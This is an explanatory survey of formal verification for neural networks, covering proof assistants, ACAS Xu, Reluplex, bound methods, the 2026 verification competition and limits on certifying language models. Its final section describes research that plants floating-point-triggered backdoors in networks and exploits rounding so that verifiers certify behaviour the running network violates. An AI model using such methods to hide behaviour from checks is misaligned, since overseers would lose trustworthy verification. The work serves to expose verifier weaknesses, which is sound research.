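# Formal verification of AI systems and their governance records: how far machine-checked proofs reach

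## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or other engineered object has a stated property. For most of the field's history, it was applied to small, critical pieces of software. The classic examples are CompCert and seL4. CompCert, the subject of Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), translates C programs into assembly code and comes with a proof that the translation behaves as the original program does. seL4 is the core of an operating system and comes with a proof that its C code conforms to a mathematical description of what it should do.

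Researchers have recently applied the same methods to artificial intelligence, proving theorems about trained AI models, the code that trains and runs them, and governance records. Governance records are the logs, receipts and reports that an organisation keeps so that others can check how it built, tested or used an AI system. The word "verified" can describe any of these, but a verified log is very different from a verified model, and it is important not to confuse them.

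A machine-checked proof is one that a program has checked, whereas mathematicians normally accept a proof once other mathematicians have read it. People state theorems in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks each finished proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. The rest of the proof assistant only helps to find proofs. A mistake there wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, because every proof has to pass the kernel.

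It does not matter who wrote a machine-checked proof, because readers have to trust only the kernel that checks it and the statement of the theorem. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a compiler researcher had a language model write a 7,800-line proof in about four days. A comparable proof had earlier taken the researcher several months. According to the same paper, CompCert took about 3 person-years and seL4 about 20.

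### A one-line program and its theorem

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. At each round it needs a position between the two ends of what is left:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

The division in this line rounds down. At the least, `mid` should lie between `low` and `high`, since otherwise the search looks outside the list. A specification is the precise statement that somebody sets out to prove. The specification here is that for all whole numbers `low` and `high` from 0 upwards, if `low` ≤ `high`, then `low` ≤ `mid` ≤ `high`.

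The proof is short. If `low` ≤ `high`, the sum is at least 2 × `low` and at most 2 × `high`, so half of it lies between the two, and rounding down cannot push it below `low`, which is itself a whole number. In Lean the theorem and its proof look like this:

```
theorem mid_between (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the specification. `omega` calls a procedure that searches for proofs about whole numbers, and the kernel then checks the proof that the procedure found. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, acceptance means that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. (An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof; Lean's logic has three standard ones.) No kernel can check whether the statement means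 what its readers think it means.

The theorem covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, whereas a test covers only one. Even if `low` and `high` only run up to the largest number that fits in an ordinary 32-bit variable, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 73 years to try them all.

Yet the line was wrong in nearly every program that used it. The theorem is about a formal description, a mathematical stand-in for the program, in which whole numbers have no upper limit, but a 32-bit integer in Java cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 2 billion, their sum wraps round to −794,967,296 and `mid` becomes −397,483,648, which is not a valid list position. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that this error had been in the Java library's binary search, which Bloch had written, for about nine years. It was also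 in a textbook version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested. The error occurs only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s.

Bloch concluded that a proof is not enough and one has to test as well. That seems right, but a proof could also have revealed the bug. If Bentley had stated the theorem about 32-bit arithmetic, the proof would have failed at the sum, where the bug was.

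### What a proof in an AI pipeline can be about

The trained network itself is the object closest to what most people care about. After training, a network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, so theorems can be proved about it as about any other function. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of specification, which is a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then meet. One much-studied example is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Accuracy on a test set, however high, does not guarantee this. A network verifier is a tool that searches for a proof of such a property or a counterexample to it. Large networks are difficult to verify. Dolcetti and colleagues note that the networks in the field's annual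 competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, whereas large language models can have hundreds of billions.

Researchers can also prove properties of the code that trains or runs a network, for instance that a program computes a derivative correctly or never writes outside its own memory. Such a theorem typically holds whatever the weights are, so it is easy to reuse. But it cannot be used to distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one, since the same correct code can run both.

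Governance records are further removed from machine-checked proof. A tamper-evident log uses cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, so that an inspector can detect later changes or deletions. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement holds, for example that a certain model produced a certain output, without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights. An attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software it was running.

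The remaining object is the checker, a program that inspects a network, a piece of code or a record and returns a verdict. Many of the strongest theorems in this area are about checkers, and these theorems are also the easiest to misread.

### From a checker to a model

Network verifiers and compilers are large programs, and large programs have bugs. One could prove the whole tool correct. A cheaper way is to have the tool output a certificate, which is evidence for its answer, and to give the certificate to a proof checker, a much simpler program that accepts or rejects it. Then only the checker needs a proof. Write C for the checker, a for the object under inspection, c for the certificate and P for the property in question. The theorem has this form:

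> For every object a and certificate c, if C accepts (a, c), then P holds of a.
>
> ∀a ∀c: C(a, c) = accept ⇒ P(a)

Leroy gives the same formula for compilers, where *a* is the source program paired with its translation and *P* is the property that the two behave alike. An unverified compiler with a verified checker of this sort offers guarantees as strong as those of a verified compiler, because the combination passes on only translations the checker has accepted.

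A checker for which the formula holds is sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim. It may still be useless, since a program that rejects everything is trivially sound. Leroy makes the same point about a compiler that always reports an error. The complementary property is completeness, which means that the tool settles every claim of the relevant kind, given enough time.

The theorem about C is an implication, so it has no consequence for a particular model m until someone produces a certificate for m, runs C on m and the certificate, and sees that C accepts. It then follows only that P holds of m.

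A proof checker's soundness theorem establishes something about a particular proof only once the checker accepts that proof. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with con-leche, a separate checker for Lean proofs that has its own soundness theorem. Everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers. The same day, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted it. Together, the soundness theorem and this check established the truth of one statement in Lean. Separate evidence that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis appears in the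 Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Instead of a verified checker, which is proved sound once and for all, one can build what *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls a "verifying" checker. It justifies each step it takes in checking a particular proof, using a simpler logical system. This shows that the particular proof is correct, but little about the checker in general. Breitner, who created con-leche, tried this first and gave it up because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

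The usefulness of a machine-checked proof varies enormously with the property it proves. Suppose a laboratory's log has an entry for 3 March that reads "model passed the safety test", and a sound checker confirms that nobody has altered the log since an auditor received its fingerprint. Assuming nobody can forge the hashes, the entry is the same as it was when the auditor received the fingerprint. This is very useful after an accident because it rules out any later change to the log. But the entry may have been false on 3 March, the test may have been a poor one, or the laboratory may have run five other tests and logged none of them. The proof covers only the log file and places no limits on how the model behaves.

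Suppose P is instead "the output stays in this range". For a network that controls a car's acceleration, one might prove that the output lies between −8 and 2 metres per second squared for every speed from 0 to 40 metres per second and every distance to the car ahead from 5 to 200 metres. This is a theorem about the model's behaviour, and it covers every input in the stated region, including those that never came up in testing. But a network could satisfy it and still speed up at 2 metres per second squared when the car ahead is 5 metres away. To rule that out, the specification has to tie the output to the input, for example by requiring the car to brake below a certain distance. The range property alone is even less informative for a language model, because the probability the model assigns to each possible next word always lies between 0 and 1, whatever it writes.

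### Where a true theorem can miss the real system

Things can still go wrong when P is the right sort of property and the kernel has accepted the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs: two in the specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. They found none in the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of looking. Three research prototypes are too small a sample to give the proportions much weight, but the pattern recurs elsewhere.

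The specification may not express what people want. For the one-line program above, the rule `mid = low` satisfies the specification. The search would still find its entry, but it would check a billion items one at a time where halving needs about thirty steps, and the theorem doesn't cover speed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake comes to light because nobody can prove a false statement. A specification that is too weak is harder to catch, because the proof succeeds without any warning. The seL4 project cautions that users may expect things of its software that none of the proved properties cover.

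The formal description may differ from what people actually run, as it did with binary search. One system that Fonseca and colleagues studied used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but it sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single duplicated message could let a user see a reply without the request it answered. seL4's confidentiality proof, which shows that secrets do not leak from one program to another, covers only the channels in its description of the hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes that real hardware has others, such as the timing of operations. With neural networks, the usual gap is that the theorem assumes exact arithmetic while the chip rounds. A company may also serve different weights in April from the ones somebody verified in March, and a theorem about the old file does not apply to the new one.

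Finally, the trusted base may be faulty. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean, including the formal description, the kernel, the axioms, the compiler and the hardware. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In the test, an AI agent attacked the program with over 105 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program depends. The runtime adds 24 to a requested size, and if the request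 is close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to a tiny number, the same kind of error as the binary-search bug.

seL4's developers advise anyone who doubts their proof to worry first about its assumptions on hardware and low-level code, because these are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof assistant. That is probably still good advice, although in 2026 the kernel of Lean, another proof assistant, turned out to have faults.

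## Proving properties of trained networks: collision avoidance and the annual competition

The best-known theorems about trained networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. An early design kept its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a network verifier of the same name and used it to prove properties of these networks. Developers of verifiers have tested their tools on the ACAS Xu networks ever since.

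Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system picks the one with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters.

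The third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues examined reads as follows:

> If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the two speeds are in feet per second. A heading of π, about 3.14, means the intruder is flying the opposite way. The property is that if an intruder is close ahead and coming almost straight at the aircraft, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation was at least 60 seconds away.

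The theorem rules out bad answers throughout its region, whereas the 1.5 million simulated encounters that earlier certification work relied on could not rule them out between the simulated points.

The theorem is still modest. The two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and the strongest turn available is 3 degrees per second. The theorem shows that the network avoids one clearly wrong answer, but not that its advice prevents a collision. Proving that it does would require a formal description of both the network and how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing work on that problem, but did not do so.

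### Reluplex and the number of cases

A neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without ReLU, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find the largest value of a linear formula over a region like the one above.

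With it, each neuron is on when its sum is positive and off when its sum is negative. Fixing the state of every neuron makes the network linear again. One could therefore solve a linear problem for each combination of states, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of "on" and "off" neurons. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems, by letting a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and then repairing the mismatch. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons, which often determines their states too. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough to determine the states of the rest.

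The results were mixed. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Property 8 was false for the one network tested, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown. The researchers planned to retrain that network. Property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the specification was at fault. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. The networks violated it because they tend to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers judged acceptable.

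The Reluplex paper also reports tests of local robustness around five input points. For one of these, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice stays the same when each input value changes by at most 0.01. Raising the limit to 0.1 increased the time to about four hours, because in a larger region more neurons could be either active or inactive.

Katz and colleagues showed that no clever algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty altogether. Deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A violating input is certainly easy to check, since one only has to run the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they turned logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as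 "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

> 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for all n clauses can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does that.

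### Bounds on a network with two neurons

Modern verifiers spend most of their effort on calculating bounds, and a very small network is enough to show how. Let x1 and x2 be any numbers from 0 to 1, and let

```
v1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)
v2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = 2·v2 − v1
```

The specification is that y is at most 1.5.

The method that takes the least computation gives each quantity an interval. The sum 2·x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 3, so v1 does too. The difference x2 − x1 lies between −1 and 1, so v2 lies between 0 and 1. The largest value of y that these intervals allow is 2·1 − 0 = 2, which is too loose a bound. But v2 can only be 1 when x2 is 1, and then v1 is at least 1. The intervals lose this connection between the two neurons. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that methods in this family can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations",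 though it adds that they work well in practice.

One remedy is to split on the sign of x2 − x1:

- If x2 ≥ x1, then v2 = x2 − x1, so y = 2·(x2 − x1) − (2·x1 + x2) = x2 − 4·x1, which is at most 1.
- If x2 < x1, then v2 = 0, so y = −(2·x1 + x2), which is at most 0.

So y is at most 1, and the specification holds. The other neuron needs no split, because 2·x1 + x2 is never negative.

Linear relaxation reaches the same answer without a split. This is the idea behind CROWN, a widely used method of calculating bounds. It encloses the bent graph of ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of the graph. Hence v2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, and

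> y ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1) − (2·x1 + x2) = 1 − 3·x1 ≤ 1.

Linear relaxation expresses the bounds as formulas in the inputs, not just numbers, so x2 cancels out and the specification does not need the split that plain intervals require.

Relaxation does not always work this well. Suppose the last line of the network is y = 2·v2 + v1. Intervals now give an upper bound of 5, and relaxation gives y ≤ 1 + x1 + 2·x2, which is at most 4. Splitting shows that the true maximum is 3, because y equals 3·x2 in one case and 2·x1 + x2 in the other. A tool that uses this relaxation therefore has to split to prove that y is at most 3.5.

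Some verifiers use zonotopes instead. A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of a list of directions. Several neurons can share a direction, so a zonotope also captures how their values depend on each other. A verifier can carry it through the linear parts of a network exactly and has to approximate only at the ReLUs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls zonotopes a good compromise between efficiency and expressive power.

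The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It calculates a bound for the whole region and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, one whose sum could still be positive or negative, and bounds the "on" and "off" cases separately. It closes every case whose bound proves the property and splits the others again.

The α and β in α,β-CROWN stand for two refinements. The lower line of a relaxation can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the α part adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound. The β part makes the bounds account for the splits made so far. Both run on graphics processors.

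For a ReLU network the search must eventually end, because a case with no undecided neurons is linear and the relaxation is exact there. But each split can double the number of open cases, so thirty undecided neurons can produce more than a billion cases, and a large network can have many thousands of undecided neurons. The search is therefore practical on large networks only if it can close cases before every neuron is decided.

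### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared such tools every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the latest round, whose results came out in July, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eight teams had entered a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

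An instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. An extended track had 245 instances from six other benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

A tool earned 10 points for proving a property that holds or for finding an input that violates it. It earned nothing if it ran out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Any tool that reported a violation had to supply the input, which the organisers then ran through the network. On each benchmark the best tool scored 100 and the others scored proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted for as much as one with 1,080.

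α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, PyRAT third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726. The winner settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. That percentage is a little flattering. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, all of which the winner settled, and without it the figure is 91%.

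The table below shows the share of instances in each regular-track benchmark that the two leading tools settled. A dash means Ladner and colleagues give no usable figure for network size.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
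| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% | 100% |
| Dist Shift (distorted handwritten digits) | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 100% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone) | 275 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Relusplitter (older instances made harder) | 13,000–625,000 | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
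| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench (artificial networks) | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 98.7% |
| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 100% | 94.8% |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |
| MetaRoom (objects seen by a moving camera) | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
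| ml4acopf (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| SoundnessBench (test of verifiers) | 1.7 million | 60 | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| YOLO (object detection) | – | 72 | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CORA (image classification) | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
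| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic signs (image classification) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classification) | – | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| ViT (image classification with transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. Four tools settled all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, which consists of logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, translated into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. These puzzles are evidently easier than the worst case, which is what the proof addresses.

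The competition also gives some idea of how much branching contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then applies linear relaxation without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu instances where the property holds. The top three tools, which also branch, proved all 139.

Vibecheck, the runner-up, is mostly the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It beat tools that research groups had developed for years, and it had no wrong answers in the regular track, whereas α,β-CROWN had one. But the organisers could penalise only errors that were discovered, so a clean record does not prove that a tool is sound.

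### Why size alone does not set the difficulty

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters and is the largest network in the table. It settled only 61.5% of the instances for the vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters.

The size of the input region is one factor in how hard a property is to prove. The VGGNet16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel changes, most neurons stay firmly on or off, so there is little to split. Networks with very few inputs are also manageable, because a tool can cut the input region into small pieces instead of splitting on neurons. Some of the TLL networks, for example, have 67 million parameters but only two inputs. In the transformer benchmark, all 3,072 input values can change at once, each by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to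 255.

The type of arithmetic also affects how hard a network is to verify. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so one split makes it exactly linear. A transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, then apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. These functions are still curved after a split, so the bounds improve more slowly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, therefore made the transformers easier to verify by giving them two or three layers and three attention heads, and by replacing the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed numbers once training is over.

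The selection of images also lowers the 61.5% figure. The team removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The remaining images were deliberately difficult, so 61.5% does not estimate how the tool would perform on ordinary images.

The same selection makes one result hard to interpret. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, and it got full marks. ACT may be right, but it was penalized for ten answers on other benchmarks, and with the easy counterexamples gone, a false "holds" here would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

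Relusplitter gives the most direct evidence that a network's size is the wrong measure of how hard it is to verify. It takes a network and a property from an older benchmark and builds another network that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided neurons, which makes the property harder to prove.

Many of the networks that verifiers can handle are too inaccurate for practical use. Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six image classifiers trained in this way. One of them, trained for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would be classified correctly under every such change. A network of the same type, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.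 The vision transformers are right about 60% of the time.

Randomised smoothing offers a statistical guarantee for networks too large for these methods. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. The size of the majority determines a radius around the input within which that answer stays the same, with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, and each answer can take thousands of runs.

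### Attempts on language models

Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and BERT-tiny (4.4 million). The method uses a relative of the zonotope to carry a set of possible values for each token (a word or piece of a word) through the network. The calculation is exact where the arithmetic allows and approximate at steps such as softmax. For GPT-2, a certificate guarantees that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same throughout a tiny neighbourhood of one input.

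*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, the tool that placed sixth in the competition, to language models. It notes that verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so they often cannot determine whether a property holds.

GPT-2 is about as large as VGGNet16, so here too the number of parameters is not the only obstacle, although today's large language models can be more than a thousand times larger. The bigger problem is that such a certificate covers only a neighbourhood of slight changes to the numbers that encode one particular input, and a rephrased question will usually fall outside that neighbourhood. The certificate also covers only one token. Chatbots often choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the text can vary even if the most likely token stays the same.

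### What the properties are about

Most of the competition's properties are of two kinds, local robustness and limits on the output for a given range of inputs. The ACAS Xu properties are of the second kind, and theorems about them are reusable because each holds for every encounter in a region. A local robustness theorem covers only small changes to one input. The 200 TinyImageNet instances, for example, concern 200 particular photographs, and any other photograph needs a new proof.

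The regions around those photographs can also be very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around a four-thousandth of a degree, which is less than a robot's camera will shake.

A proof of global robustness would cover all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues formulated the property using two copies of the same network, whose outputs must be close whenever their inputs are close. This formulation doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small region. In 2017, Reluplex could prove the property only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* returns to the problem, and a later section describes global proofs about a small transformer. Since 2026, the competition's file format has allowed properties that involve several networks.

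Two benchmarks come closer to safety in the everyday sense because they include the motion that the ACAS Xu theorems leave out. Cersyve combines a controller, the physical system it controls and a safety certificate, and the property is that the system never leaves a safe set of states. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a flying drone. The top two tools in the table settled every instance. But these networks have at most a few thousand parameters, and in LSNC-ReLU the physics is replaced by another small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the theorem applies to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

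The benchmark closest to people's worries about chatbots is safeNLP. One of its two small networks is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The other deals with medical questions. Each instance is built from variations of a sentence that keep its meaning. A separate language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The property to be proved is that the network answers correctly everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these lists.

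The leading tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 instances and refuted it for 662. Even where it holds, nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, and a new way of phrasing the question may fall outside the box. The theorem also covers only whether the question is recognised, not whether the chatbot then answers truthfully.

It would be much harder to specify that a language model's replies are not harmful or deceptive than to specify collision avoidance. A condition on the output could rule out certain words, but a harmful reply might contain none of them and a harmless one might contain several. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what is true and arguably on what the model has represented internally. Nobody has a formula for "deceptive" or "harmful", so even a very fast verifier would have no property to prove.

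*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on certifying transformers has concentrated on robustness, and instead proposes bounds on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour. This seems to suit the problem better, since a developer wants to know how often a model fails, not only whether it is stable around one prompt. Someone still has to supply a test that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones.

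A second network can serve as the test, as it does in the cGAN benchmark. The benchmark's networks generate pictures of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the property is that the vehicle appears at about that distance. There is no formula for this in terms of pixels, so the benchmark joins the generator to another network that estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier treats the two as one. In principle, one could join a language model to a judge trained to recognise deception and verify the pair. The theorem would be that no prompt in a certain region leads to a reply that the judge marks as deceptive. This could be true even if some of the replies were lies that the judge missed.

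## Checking the tools that verify neural networks

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no comparable test when a network verifier reports that a property holds. The rules of the 2026 competition did not require evidence for such answers. Most of them are probably right, but rounding and ordinary bugs can cause a verifier to give a wrong answer.

### Rounding

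Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Hence, working from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic,

> 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 = 0
>
> 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 = 1

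In 64-bit arithmetic, both results are 1. The value of a sum therefore depends on the precision and the order of the additions, and a neural network consists largely of long sums.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small image classifiers. They took an image for which the network was locally robust and dimmed it until the verifier could only just confirm that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors altered it.

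They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image on which the running network did what the verifier had reported impossible. The attack worked best against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, succeeding in half of the 64 cases.

The researchers deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so this does not mean that a quarter of ordinary verification results are wrong. Tools that approximate are also less vulnerable to this attack. CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the dimmed digits, so it gave no wrong answers about them. But Jia and Rinard then constructed a network with chosen weights for which CROWN gave a wrong answer, and they found counterexamples in all five implementations.

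Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin for rounding errors guarantees nothing, since somebody who controls the weights may be able to magnify those errors at will. For example, verifying changes of up to 0.1 would not guarantee robustness even up to 0.09999.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected it to a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers when the neuron's value is 0. The resulting network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN is built, and none reliably detected a backdoor of this type.

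Other backdoors were triggered by the order of the additions. With the same library on a graphics processor, one network classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. All ten configurations detected that backdoor. None reliably detected the most difficult version, though it also did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

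A verifier that calculated in exact arithmetic would not solve this problem, because its results would apply to a network running in exact arithmetic, which almost nobody uses. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns that exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network people actually run. They proved that the usual ways of calculating bounds do not give practical soundness if the order of additions can vary, as it often does on parallel hardware. Interval bounds can be practically sound if the order is fixed and known, and the verifier uses the same order and rounding rules. The paper does not offer a verifier that does this for real deployments.

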